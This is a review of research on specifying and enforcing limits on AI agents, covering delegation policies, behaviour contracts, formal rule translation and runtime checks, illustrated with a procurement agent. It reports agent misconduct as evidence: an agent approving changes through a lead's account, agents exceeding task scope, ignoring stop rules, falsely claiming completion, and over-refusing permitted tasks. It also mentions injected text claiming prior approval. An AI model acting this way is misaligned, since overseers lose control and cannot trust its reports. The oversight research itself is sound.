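Anthropic and Irregular had a prompt and a set of network settings, but no agreed statement of whether the test machines should have internet access. Arora and colleagues propose that teams write such statements for their agents in a document separate from the prompts, schemas and policies that put them into effect. The document would cover what they call the delegated-autonomy boundary: what people hand over to the agent, with how much authority, under what oversight, and how control returns to them. Their argument rests on four premises:

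1. What to delegate, with what authority and oversight, is a requirements decision.
2. Teams currently bury this decision in prompts, tool schemas and runtime policies.
3. As long as it is buried there, nobody can review, test or trace it as a decision.
4. High-risk and regulated uses need review, testing and traceability.

They conclude that the decision needs an artefact of its own.

### Who decides what the agent may do

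An engineer can enforce a spending limit of EUR 500 as easily as one of EUR 50,000, so the choice between them isn't technical, and someone accountable for the budget has to make it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues similarly from a security perspective that accountable people must decide in advance which actions need review and which they may never delegate. They must record these decisions in a delegation policy, which the agent works within but doesn't write, and revisit it as conditions change.

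One objection is that teams often learn what they need only by running the agent. Yu and Zhao's agent had faithfully retrieved the figures before they discovered that their bank's managers wanted causes. Breaux and Singhal describe this as normal in software development. For example, a developer who connects a program to an audio library may find that the library requires a format nobody had mentioned. A document written beforehand could therefore be mostly guesses.

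The objection is convincing for much of what an agent should do, but less so for what it must not do. A company doesn't need to run a procurement agent to know that the agent shouldn't approve its own vendors. Teams can also work out some limits systematically. Ge and colleagues describe a method by Doshi and colleagues that starts from what the people affected could lose. For a calendar agent, concerns about privacy and timely communication led to rules that it must withhold unrelated private information and notify attendees after an event changes. Nobody has yet evaluated the method in real workflows.

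For everything else, the document has to be easy to revise. Breaux and Singhal also note that developers who leave the coding to an agent no longer run into the gaps themselves. The agent runs into them instead and may fill them without telling anyone. Discovering gaps late is therefore a reason to write down the choices as they come up.

### Are prompts already requirements?

A good objection to the claim that teams bury these decisions comes from Vogelsang, who co-wrote the proposal and stated in *From Specifications to Prompts* (2024) that "prompts are expressions of requirements". On this view, the sentence that tells the agent to ask a manager is the requirement, and a second document only repeats it.

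Some experiments support treating prompts this way. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), 30 novices received either conventional prompting training or training in stating clear and complete requirements. The requirements training produced gains of 20%, compared with 1% for conventional training. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a pilot with 76 pairs of scenarios. In that pilot, a coding agent never exceeded its task when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, but exceeded it in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

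These results show that stating requirements helps and that a prompt is a useful place to state them, but not that it should be the only place. Vogelsang himself asks which prompts come from which requirements, and whether requirements back up everything in a prompt. Neither question makes sense if the requirements are stated only in the prompt. He left open whether prompts are more like requirements documents, temporary working material or very high-level code.

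In his example of a dice game, the prompt said that a player loses when their points are "too low", and ChatGPT set the boundary at zero without asking. The program then had an exact rule that no person had chosen. A procurement agent told to get approval for "large" orders would likewise have to invent a figure.

A better reply is that the prompt is only one of several places where a requirement can appear. The EUR 5,000 limit can be in a prompt, a schema, a Python function and a Rego file. If the prompt counts as the requirement, so do the other three, and when they disagree there is no basis for deciding which is right. An agent with a single prompt and no tools that spend money or change records doesn't have this problem, so it benefits much less from a separate document.

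The evidence that teams bury decisions is weaker than the confident wording suggests. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 disclose no internal safety evaluations and 23 have no third-party testing. They acknowledge that a company may test without disclosing it. The figures also concern testing, not where teams write requirements. A survey of 10,008 repositories, cited by Abdo and Brom, is more relevant. It found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declare permission boundaries, though this result is only indicative. Some of those teams may have put the boundaries elsewhere, but others may never have decided on any. Teams that never decided would have to do so when writing the document, rather than recover an earlier decision.

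### What version control records

Engineers can keep prompts and policies under version control, which stores each version of a file with its author and date. Colleagues can review each change, and software can test it. This is a serious objection to the claim that nobody can review or trace a decision embedded in a prompt or policy.

But an edit history doesn't necessarily record the decision behind an edit. If someone changes 5000 to 8000, the history shows who made the change and when, but not whether the head of procurement agreed, unless someone adds a note. Developers often don't. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study of real projects in which developers documented only 21.9% of prompt changes. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso et al., 2026) adds that when a developer works out a change in conversation with an AI assistant,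 the reasoning stays in a chat log and the reviewer sees only the code. That paper relies mostly on practitioners' reports and describes itself as a first step, not a validated theory.

Even an approval in the history may not have come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a fintech start-up that required someone other than the author to review each change. Of the 263 changes merged after the start-up began enforcing this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

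A disciplined team could make decisions in a prompt traceable by recording the owner, reason and date of every change. An agent with the technical lead's account could approve changes to a separate document as well as to a prompt. The practical advantage of a separate document is that the head of procurement can review a page of limits without picking them out from tool names and instructions about date formats. Developers seem unlikely to tidy up the prompt for her. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) analysed 1,262 changed prompts and found that restructuring made up only 2.0% of the changes.

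Abdo and Brom's workflow for coding agents suggests what a fuller record might contain. Before any work starts, the user approves a decision record that lists the rejected alternatives, the consequences, and an observable event that should trigger a review. A reviewing model checks this record and each later plan against a fixed list of defects before the user approves them. In four projects, its first reviews reported faults serious enough to block 15 of 20 documents. This suggests there are faults to catch before an agent acts, although Abdo and Brom ran all the projects themselves and had no comparison group.

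The same study shows that writing a rule down does not ensure that an agent follows it. The workflow instructed the main agent to stop whenever it found changes that no task had declared. The agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases. The rule was easy to find and review, but almost nothing outside the model enforced it.

### Small projects and large risks

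A simple agent, such as one that renames photos, doesn't need a delegation policy. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners who write specifications for coding agents to follow. They reported more reliable agents, but also more planning and review, and they used specifications mainly for new features.

Arora and colleagues accept that the effort should depend on the risk, with rigorous assurance in healthcare and only basic operational boundaries for low-risk developer tools. This answers the objection as long as people don't mistake a small project for a low-risk one. One employee could connect an agent to the company's purchasing system in an afternoon, and it could spend as much as an agent that took a team a year to build. Half a page of requirements might be enough for such an agent, but it would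 need to be written before the agent places its first order.

### When the document goes out of date

The most practical objection is that a second document will drift away from the system. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) says this usually happens because developers change the code and keep putting off the update to the specification. The tests still pass, but that doesn't establish that the specification and the code agree. An agent that later relies on the old specification will produce work that doesn't fit the system. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents that suggests how easily agents can be misled by an outdated document. When nobody gave a corrective instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed an outdated instruction file instead of the existing code.

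For a limit on authority, however, the document may be right and the code wrong. If the limit is EUR 5,000 in the document and EUR 8,000 in the code, somebody may have raised it without permission. Deleting the document would remove the discrepancy, which is the only sign that something was wrong.

That sign is useful only if somebody looks for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners described comparing specifications with code mainly when they completed a change, not over time. They also found that implementation detail may help agents but makes specifications more likely to decay. A delegation policy can leave out most of this detail. If the company changes its agent framework, it may have to rewrite an instruction to call `find_unused_approval`, but it can keep the rule "Purchases above EUR 5,000 need approval".

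Breaux and Singhal distinguish three kinds of specification: one that guides only the first version of the code, one that a team maintains alongside the code and checks through tests, and one from which software generates the code. A delegation policy needs to be at least the second kind. Generating everything from the policy would largely remove the drift, but Arora and colleagues list this as a research problem.

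It is not clear whether teams would do this work. Ge and colleagues found limited evidence on how to maintain agreed requirements through successive versions. Feedback from two senior practitioners, one with experience of agents in businesses and one from healthcare, shaped Arora and colleagues' proposal. Their paper reports no field trial and presents its two artefacts as a starting point. Two experienced people can catch an impractical idea, but their feedback can't show that other teams would keep the document current or that the document would prevent harm.

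### Whether to build an agent at all

The first artefact is the Agency Justification Record (AJR), which a team completes before it chooses an architecture. In it, the team has to explain why a simpler design, such as a fixed workflow or a single model call, would not be enough. A task should meet most of six criteria to justify using an agent. Arora and colleagues apply the criteria to two invented examples.

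The first is a hospital discharge system. One agent checks a patient's medication against hospital and pharmacy records, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and a third drafts instructions for the patient. An orchestrator agent coordinates them and passes unresolved conflicts to clinical staff. The other example is a code review agent that would read proposed changes to a program, apply style rules and post comments for the developer.

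| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended steps | Yes: many exceptions across several systems | No: the team can list most steps in advance |
| Unstructured material | Yes: clinical notes and insurers' letters | No: structured changes and explicit rules |
| Actions across systems | Yes: patient records and insurers' systems | No: it only reads code changes |
| Progress that people can evaluate | Yes: medication checks and clinician's sign-off | Yes: accuracy of the comments |
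| Bounded risk | Yes: a clinician must approve | Yes: a developer checks before posting |
| Measurable advantage over the alternative | Yes: at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes | No: little expected gain |

The discharge system meets all six criteria. The code review agent fails four, so the AJR records a decision to reject it in favour of a simpler pipeline in which a prompted model comments on the changes. The team keeps the AJR so it can later see why it didn't build an agent.

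The rejection depends on how narrowly the team defines code review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a broader task, in which software infers what a developer wanted from an AI-written change, lists what the change did, and scores the difference. This task is much more ambiguous than checking style rules. It might still not need an agent, but the team would have to complete the record again.

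The "yes" for the discharge system's advantage means only that the team has chosen a target, since nobody can measure the benefit of an agent that doesn't exist. Committing to a figure in advance makes it harder to declare success afterwards, but 90 episodes may be too few. Suppose errors normally occur in one episode in five, or 18 in 90. A 20% reduction would mean at most 14 errors. Even if the agent made no difference, chance would produce a result that good about 18% of the time.

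The AJR also has four conditions that rule out an agent regardless of the other answers:

- A fixed workflow already performs adequately.
- Nobody can verify the outcomes.
- The actions are irreversible or high-stakes.
- The team proposes several agents because the design looks neat, not because it has demonstrated gains.

The discharge system doesn't clearly pass these tests. The task is high-stakes, because a medication error can kill a patient. The system qualifies only if the condition applies to the agent's own actions rather than the whole discharge, since those actions are mostly reading, comparing and drafting. But the limits on those actions are in the delegation policy, which the team is supposed to write afterwards. In practice, the team would need drafts of both documents at once. The example also includes no evidence that four agents would do better than one.

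It is harder to say whether procurement needs an agent. The agent has to read contracts and quotes in different formats and work across several systems, but the steps for buying office chairs hardly vary. If the company buys mostly chairs and printer paper from three vendors, an ordinary order form might be enough, and most of the questions about where to write the agent's rules would not arise.

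### The discharge agent's delegation policy

If the AJR justifies an agent, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy (ADP). It complements the usual requirements specification, which covers users' goals, functions and quality. The ADP has six parts, shown here with some of the entries for the discharge system.

| Part | Entries for the discharge system |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Succeed when staff or agents have resolved or escalated every medication discrepancy and a clinician has signed off; stop if chart data remain missing for two hours |
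| Authority | Three tiers, described below |
| Information and memory | Delete the patient's context when the episode closes; keep only anonymised patterns |
| Coordination | Escalate conflicts between agents; hand over to the on-call clinician after a time limit |
| Assurance | Log every access to data; test with discharge notes written to mislead the model |
| Evolution | After a model upgrade, repeat the tests of tier boundaries and escalation, and obtain clinical sign-off |

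The authority part sorts actions into three tiers by how much oversight they need. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without review. In the advisory tier, it may propose an action, but a person must approve the action before the agent takes it. The agent may never take an action in the prohibited tier, whatever instructions it receives.

Suppose the hospital's records list a blood thinner for a patient and the pharmacy's records don't. The medication agent can compare the two lists on its own because that task is in the autonomous tier. It reports the discrepancy to the orchestrator, which drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, as the advisory tier requires. No agent may change the standing medication order, sign the discharge or send the instructions to the patient. A clinician in a hurry can't override this prohibition by telling the agent to send the instructions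 anyway.

This is much clearer than a prompt that tells an agent to "involve clinicians where appropriate", but the example has gaps. One agent deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, yet the tiers cover only looking up schedules, not booking an appointment or submitting a request to an insurer. A short illustration can't list every action, but a working policy would need a default for unlisted ones, and the safest would be to prohibit them.

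The rule on conflicts is also ambiguous. The paper's text requires the orchestrator to escalate them to a clinician and not resolve them itself, but its table has it escalate unresolved conflicts after "N attempts". An engineer would have to decide what the orchestrator may attempt, and how many times. But a clinician could notice the ambiguity by reading two lines, without searching the orchestration code.

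For the procurement agent, adding a vendor would be in the prohibited tier and searching catalogues would be in the autonomous tier. Creating a purchase order would be autonomous up to EUR 5,000 and advisory above that, so some actions need conditions as well as a tier. The rule that supplier rankings must be fair doesn't fit any tier, because it concerns how well the agent does something it is allowed to do. It could go under purpose, as a criterion for success, and a way to challenge a ranking could go under coordination.

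### One policy in several places

Arora and colleagues propose the ADP as a single specification, but they also describe it as "distributed across prompts, schemas, policy engines, and monitors". If this means the text itself is spread across those places, the ADP would have the same problem it is supposed to solve.

On a more charitable reading, there is one document, and several mechanisms put it into effect. This fits the paper's research agenda, which includes methods for turning the document into tool constraints, monitors and evaluation plans. Arora and colleagues say that existing tools can already encode permission lists, memory retention periods and approval triggers, but that the agent's purpose and its duty to record sources need a richer notation.

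Even so, the mechanisms may not implement what the text says. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a similar central record, called a mandate, which a person creates by authorising an agent and can later revoke. Software must then translate the mandate into intentions, policy and a profile, and the paper lists this step among the first places where delegation can fail. Ge and colleagues describe an HR chatbot whose requirements included security concerns raised in interviews with employees, but the developers left the organisation's specific safeguards out of the prototype. Someone who read only the requirements might have assumed that the safeguards existed.

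To keep the ADP one document, a team has to add a rule about which text counts. If the document and the prompt disagree, the document states the company's requirement, and the team treats the difference as a fault to investigate. Every change to a requirement then has to start in the document. Each clause also needs an identifier, a version and an owner, so that people can connect it with its copies. For the approval rule, a clause could look like this:

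```text
Clause:       A-2, version 3
Owner:        head of procurement
Requirement:  The agent may place an order by itself only if the whole
              purchase costs EUR 5,000 or less, including tax and
              delivery. Above that, the cost-centre manager decides.
Purchase:     everything that one cost centre orders from one vendor
              within thirty days
Reason:       keeps large commitments with the budget holder
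Review when:  managers approve more than 95% of requests unchanged
```

The prompt, the approval gate and the Rego policy would each cite "A-2, version 3". If the head of procurement raises the limit to EUR 8,000, the clause becomes version 4, and an engineer can search for anything that still cites version 3. An engineer can also search the code for limits that cite no clause, and somebody then has to find out whether anyone approved them.

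An engineer could update the version number in a citation and forget to change the amount in the code, so the company still needs a test that proposes an order for EUR 7,200 under the old limit and another for EUR 8,100 under the new one.

The clause does not list the places where it takes effect, because a list kept by hand would soon be out of date. A program can compile the list by searching for "A-2" whenever someone needs it. If the search finds only the system prompt, the head of procurement knows that the approval rule depends entirely on the model following it.

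## Behaviour contracts and specifications that software can check

A person can learn from clause A-2 what the procurement agent may order. But the clause doesn't specify how a program should judge whether a run followed the rule, what the agent should do if the vendor list is unavailable, or how often it must succeed in tests before the company lets it spend money. Several proposals from 2026 add this information so that software can check an agent against its specification. They differ mainly in how the specification reaches the running agent. Tests and policies can cite it, a program can translate it into instructions or formal rules, or software can enforce it while the agent works.

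### A contract that tests and policies cite

In Song's Agentic Behavior Engineering, people write the tests and policies by hand and cite the contract in them. The method adapts Design by Contract, an older technique in which a programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs, what will be true afterwards and what must stay true throughout. Ordinary code is supposed to give the same output for the same input, so a program can check such statements directly. An agent may reach a good result by several routes and fail now and then, so Song's contract has five parts:

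- **Context:** who is asking, with what authority, and what evidence the agent needs before it acts.
- **Inputs:** the request or event that starts the work.
- **Acceptable outcomes:** a set of results, any of which satisfies the contract.
- **Verdict:** a procedure that grades a run as pass, fail or indeterminate.
- **Operating limits:** the maximum time, cost and number of tool calls, together with absolute security prohibitions.

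A short contract for the procurement agent, adapted from Song's template, could look like this:

```yaml
id: purchase-order
version: 1.0.0
status: draft
owner: head of procurement
situation:
  trigger: An employee asks the agent to buy something.
  preconditions: [The employee is logged in and has a cost centre.]
  acceptable_outcomes:
    - R01: The agent places a correct order.
    - R02: The agent asks for approval or explains why it cannot order.
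grounding:
  definitions:
    - A purchase is everything that one cost centre orders from one
      vendor within thirty days.
  required_evidence: [approved vendors, catalogue price, earlier orders]
  freshness_rules: [The vendor list is at most one hour old.]
behavior:
  must_not:
    - R03: Order from a vendor who is not on the approved list.
  abstain_when:
    - R04: Required evidence is missing or out of date.
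  escalate_when:
    - R05: The purchase exceeds EUR 5,000 including tax and delivery,
        and the cost-centre manager has not approved it.
acceptance_criteria:
  safety: R03, R04 and R05 hold in all five trials of every test case.
  quality: R01 or R02 is met in all five trials of 95% of test cases.
  limits: At most 40 tool calls and ten minutes per request.
```

If the company also keeps an Agentic Delegation Policy, R05 should cite clause A-2 instead of repeating the amount.

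For the forty chairs at EUR 7,200, the agent satisfies the contract by sending the manager an approval request. It may search the catalogues in any order. An ordinary program compares the vendor with the list and looks for an approval, while a language model might grade whether the agent explained the delay clearly to the employee. A run must pass both checks. If a grader can't reach a conclusion, Song counts the run as a failure for a safety rule but leaves it out of the statistics for a quality rule.

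R04 deals with the mistake of treating a failed lookup as zero, which is easy to make in code. If the agent asks the purchasing system for earlier orders and the connection fails, a program with this error lets a second order of EUR 3,000 through. Song therefore distinguishes four results of a lookup: it returned a value, it worked but found nothing, it failed, or its data are out of date. After a failed lookup, the agent has to abstain or hand over the decision and name what is missing. The contract's owner decides whether "found nothing" means that there were no earlier orders. That interpretation is reasonable only if the system records all orders.

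Each rule keeps its number permanently. If the company retires R03, nobody may reuse the number, so a log entry from March that cites R03 still refers to the same rule in October. The Rego policy, the tests and the logs cite R05, but the contract doesn't mention any of them. An engineer can rename `create_purchase_order` without changing the contract, so the head of procurement doesn't have to approve a new version.

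As with clause A-2, someone who wants to know where R05 takes effect has to search for it. Song adds an automatic check that every rule has at least one scenario and one automated test. A scenario is a short description of a situation and the expected result. Song requires ordinary, borderline, failure and hostile scenarios. For R05, these could include a purchase of exactly EUR 5,000, a price service that doesn't respond, and a vendor who claims on its web page that the manager has already agreed. The check would detect a missing test for R05, but not a test that mistakenly uses EUR 50,000 instead of EUR 5,000.

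A contract may also require evidence the company doesn't have. If a fifth of past orders have no cost centre, nobody can reliably calculate the total for a purchase as the contract defines it. Song wants teams to examine real records before they approve a contract. The owner can then have the data repaired, narrow the rule, or tell the agent to abstain when the evidence is missing.

### Success in every trial

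An agent may handle a request correctly once and get the same request wrong the next time. Song therefore uses pass^k, a measure from the agent benchmark τ-bench. A test case satisfies pass^k only if all *k* independent trials succeed, and the pass^k rate is the share of cases that do. The similarly named pass@k counts a case if at least one of the *k* trials succeeds, so it shows whether an agent can do a task but not whether it does so reliably.

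If each trial succeeds with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that eight in a row succeed is

```text
0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66
```

So a procurement agent that looks excellent in single trials would get through eight orders without a mistake only about two times in three.

This calculation assumes that every case is equally hard. An agent could instead succeed every time on 95% of cases and fail every time on the rest. Its average would still be 95%, and its pass^8 rate would also be 95%. That agent would be much easier to repair, because an engineer could reproduce its failures.

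For safety rules, Song requires a pass^k rate of 100%, with *k* between 3 and 5. An agent that occasionally breaks a rule can still meet this requirement. If the agent breaks R05 in 1% of runs and the team tests it on twenty cases with five trials each, it has about a 37% chance of completing all 100 runs without a violation. Having no violations in 100 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 3%. Testing can catch frequent faults, but a company that can't accept an occasional unauthorised order also needs a check on the live call, which Song's method requires as well.

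The result also depends on what counts as success. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) examines recorded runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores the final state of a database. Claude 3.7, an older model, succeeded in all four trials on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When success also required breaking none of 37 written rules in any trial, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. A procurement agent could similarly deliver the right chairs every time and still skip a required step.

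An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ask a manager about everything, even a EUR 900 order of printer paper. This never breaks R05, and R02 seems to permit it. Song therefore sorts each run into one of five classes: a prohibited action, an incorrect conclusion, an avoidable abstention, an appropriate abstention or a correct resolution. Teams set a limit on avoidable abstentions so that an agent can't pass its safety tests by handing over all its work.

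Song reports no controlled experiment but illustrates the method with two examples, the first of which doesn't involve a language model. In it, a small program has to allocate 600 kW of power demand to two data centres. One has 400 kW available, and the other has no capacity record. The usual code treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kW, whereas the version written to the contract reports insufficient evidence. If the second data centre does have zero capacity, both versions correctly report the shortage.

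The second example, about an agent that approves product reviews, uses invented numbers. A prompt edit raises the overall pass^5 rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of 20 test cases, so the release fails. (The example's counts actually add up to 95.5%, which would make the overall score even more misleading.) Song has often encountered this pattern in practice, and it is plausible, but the example can't show how common it is or whether teams with a contract release fewer faulty agents. Song calls a controlled study the most important next step.

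### Generating instructions from a contract

Citing a contract doesn't update the prompt, the policy or the tests, so an engineer still has to edit them after each change. GovernSpec, an earlier project by Liu, is meant to reduce this work. A team writes one YAML contract for a task, and a compiler checks its form and generates several files for agents from it. The software can also import existing files and test an agent's outputs against fixed assertions.

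Liu's contractual skills apply the same idea to a file that the agent reads directly. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Its main file, SKILL.md, is usually free prose. Liu divides it into up to fourteen sections, such as inputs, permissions, points that need human approval, evidence, output and handover. A team can write the file by hand or derive it from a GovernSpec contract.

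The agent still receives text, so the headings may not improve on ordinary prose with the same content. Liu tested this with fifteen invented tasks in sales, finance and code review. Eight models completed each task without a skill, with a short skill, with a long skill in ordinary prose, and with a contractual skill. Other models graded the 960 outputs.

With all eight models, the contractual version scored higher than the short skill or no skill. Compared with the long prose version, it scored slightly higher with six models and slightly lower with two. The differences ranged from −0.008 to +0.081 points, on average scores close to 5. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to have come from the information rather than the headings. The headings did make automatic checking easier. With GPT-5.5, all 30 contractual outputs contained the required sections, although the checker had been designed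 around the contractual format.

In a second experiment, Liu rewrote eight public skills as contracts. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%, a much larger effect than in the first experiment. But the second had no long prose version for comparison, so the rewritten skills may have done better only because they contained rules the originals lacked.

The third experiment gave the models simulated tools, including high-risk ones that rejected every call. The following totals combine Liu's results for all eight models.

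| Instructions | Attempts to use high-risk tools |
|---|---|
| No skill | 42 |
| Short skill | 4 |
| Long skill in prose | 8 |
| Contractual skill | 6 |

Each of the three skills helped a great deal. The shortest did best, but the differences between them are too small to mean much. The main reason to generate files from one contract is that the copies should still agree after somebody changes a rule, and none of the experiments tested this.

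### Translating prose into formal rules

A company can also translate its contract into rules that a policy engine enforces on every call. This offers more protection than a skill, but somebody has to turn the prose into logic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from companies and universities, argues that security should never depend on the model behaving well, and that formal policies should constrain it from outside. According to the paper, existing methods for writing such policies from prose typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

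In the paper, a translation is correct if the prose and the formal policy entail each other, meaning that they agree about which actions are allowed in every situation the system can reach. A policy fails if it allows an oversized order that the prose forbids or blocks printer paper that the prose allows.

As with the Rego rule that used the net price, correct enforcement can't make up for a wrong translation. The same can happen with rules about the order of events. Someone could translate "no large order before the manager approves" into temporal logic, a notation for such rules:

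```text
(not large_order) until approval
```

This works for the forty chairs, because the agent has to wait for the manager. But the company wanted each approval to cover one particular purchase, and the first approval satisfies the formula for the rest of the run. The agent could then order desks for EUR 20,000 without asking anyone. A mathematical proof that the enforcement works would still be valid, since it would only show that the agent obeyed this formula.

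Nobody can fully automate the test for mutual entailment, because prose is ambiguous and a model that judges the translation may be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides this difficulty into three research problems. The first is to give the translator agreed meanings for terms such as "purchase" and "approved". The second is to find out whether a restricted form of prose would make the comparison more reliable. The third is to develop a translation method that limits how far the policy can differ from the prose and keeps up when the prose changes. A contract with fixed fields and definitions might help with the first two, but none of the experiments on contracts described here measured this.

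Some partial checks exist. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent system uses a language model to turn each sentence into a formula with blanks. Ordinary software fills the blanks from a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how many times, and with what amount. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language for a person to review.

This review may not catch the mistake about the desks. The head of procurement could read "The agent places no large order until there is an approval" and accept it, because she might have put it that way herself. She would be more likely to notice the problem if she saw a few example runs, including one with chairs, an approval and then desks. Song's scenarios could serve this purpose.

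ContrAgent also checks whether an agent could satisfy each rule and whether any rules conflict. For example, it would catch a conflict between a rule that requires placing an order immediately and one that forbids placing it before approval. It can't detect when a consistent set of rules differs from what the company meant.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks from seven domains, including banks, hotels and libraries. In some tasks, the user asks for something the organisation's procedure forbids. The table shows the percentage results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per domain.

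| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| A second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when there were many conditions. With ten or more conditions, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, whereas with ContrAgent the rate never fell below 77%. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

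This is good evidence for enforcing formal rules outside the model, although two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. It is weaker evidence about translating rules into formal ones. Xiao and colleagues compiled their rules from SOPBench, which supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, so most of the ambiguity had already been removed. The procurement department's rules would be harder to translate.

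### Letting software decide when the work is done

Other systems, such as Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), enforce a specification directly during the run. According to Song, these contracts combine preconditions, invariants, governance policies and ways to recover from a violation. They define satisfaction probabilistically and come with formal bounds on how far behaviour can drift. Bhardwaj also built a library to enforce the contracts and evaluated it with several models on the AgentContract-Bench benchmark.

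Song considers these results stronger evidence than anything in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, and suggests that such a library could enforce contracts written with Song's method. Xiao and colleagues contrast Bhardwaj's probabilistic approach with their own yes-or-no rules. A probability seems appropriate for how clearly the procurement agent explains a ranking. A yes-or-no rule suits the EUR 5,000 limit better, because a manager has either approved the order or not.

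*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: most agents decide for themselves when they have finished, and they are often wrong. On 87 SkillsBench tasks, in which agents use tools to produce files, seven models followed 79.6% to 86.4% of the instructions that the paper's software had extracted. The share of runs in which a model claimed to be finished was 29 to 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed the benchmark's tests.

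Their system, SpecHarness, lets the agent propose actions and ask to finish, but other software decides whether the requirements have been met. It works roughly as follows.

1. A language model extracts requirements from the task, the skills and the available files, and links each one to its source.
2. Requirements that software can check reliably become mandatory. Vague or subjective ones remain advice to the agent.
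3. The agent proposes an action, and the software can block it if it breaks a mandatory requirement.
4. After the action, a separate check examines what actually changed and records a pass or fail in a ledger that the agent can't edit.
5. If something that the result depends on changes later, the result expires and the software has to check again.
6. The agent may finish only when every mandatory requirement has a current pass.

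Suppose the procurement agent reports that it has ordered the forty chairs. The software looks for the order in the purchasing system, compares the vendor with the approved list and looks up the manager's approval. If the agent then changes the order to fifty chairs, the approval check result expires. The rule that supplier rankings must be fair would remain advisory, so the agent could finish even if its ranking was unfair.

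SpecHarness raised the average pass rate of the seven models on SkillsBench from 61.1% to 73.1%, and every model improved significantly. On GuideBench, which contains 1,042 decisions under written guidelines, the average rose from 86.2% to 91.3%. Tests and answer keys separate from SpecHarness determined these rates. But the agents in SpecHarness also received feedback and could repair their mistakes, and Li and colleagues didn't match the amount of computation used with and without SpecHarness. As in Prifti and colleagues' experiment with code changes, feedback and extra attempts may account for much of the gain.

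Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When they removed the ledger's authority over completion, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate fell from 85.1% to 81.6%, and the reported share of runs that were accepted despite failing rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. Under the paper's definitions, 81.6% and 25.3% can't both be right, because if 81.6% of runs passed, at most 18.4% could have failed and still been accepted. The figures for AgentSpec, a competing method, have the same problem. The pass rates may well be correct, but the evidence that the ledger itself prevents false completion needs to be checked.

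SpecHarness can also miss requirements during translation. In a trial on 14 other tasks, the chosen language model found 77 of 81 annotated requirements. A missed requirement never enters the ledger, so it can't stop the agent from finishing. If the model missed "including tax", the software could accept an order that costs too much once tax is added.

Blocking an action in advance is harder than checking it afterwards, because the software has to control every route to the same effect. Li and colleagues found 11 failures in 1,628 tests of the controls, and they no longer claim prevention for the affected routes. In the end, the software could block violations in advance for 44% of the mandatory requirements on SkillsBench, and it checked the result afterwards for the other 56%. Checking afterwards is fine for a badly formatted file, which the agent can correct before anyone uses it, but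 it may be too late for a purchase order unless the vendor accepts a cancellation.

### Does the field lack a shared discipline?

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that all this work lacks a common foundation. They divide the oversight of agents into five layers: making behaviour visible, specifying what people want, controlling actions, evaluating results and escalating problems. The other four layers depend on specification, because a monitor needs a definition of what to flag and a test needs a threshold. Yet Kumar and Jha find that specification has no shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining the work of different teams, or practices for governing changes.

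These papers don't seem to share a vocabulary. Song uses "contract" to mean a document with five parts, while Liu uses it to mean a way to arrange a skill file. For Xiao and colleagues, a contract is a pair of formulas, one for what the agent may assume about its surroundings and one for what it must then guarantee. Li and colleagues call their checkable requirements "obligations". A company also couldn't load Song's R05 into ContrAgent without rewriting it.

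The claim that the field has none of the four things is too strong. Kumar and Jha themselves say that the policy language Cedar has a formal meaning, rules that can be combined, and versioned governance. Song's contracts have owners, versions and a review process. Kumar and Jha fairly reply that each of these systems covers only a fragment of what agents need. They base their finding on their own reading of a range of systems and leave a structured survey to later work.

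They propose six principles for a good specification:

- People who know the subject can write it.
- Specifications from different teams combine without one silently overriding another.
- The same term means the same thing in every system.
- The rules assume that the agent or an outsider may try to break them.
- Every decision by the software is traceable to a version of the specification.
- Changes follow a set process under a named authority.

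None of these is new, as Kumar and Jha acknowledge, but together they make a useful checklist. The third would matter as soon as the finance department ran its own agent. If "purchase" included tax for one agent but not for the other, both could follow a EUR 5,000 limit, yet one could approve an order that the other rejected.

Some of the principles conflict. The head of procurement can write "large orders need approval" without help, but software can't enforce a rule that vague. Kumar and Jha want to solve this problem with templates, examples and a compiler. They have partly built CARMA, a prototype for agents that load data into company databases, but report no measured results. Their three sample specifications, for a data warehouse, travel bookings and medication doses, are illustrations.

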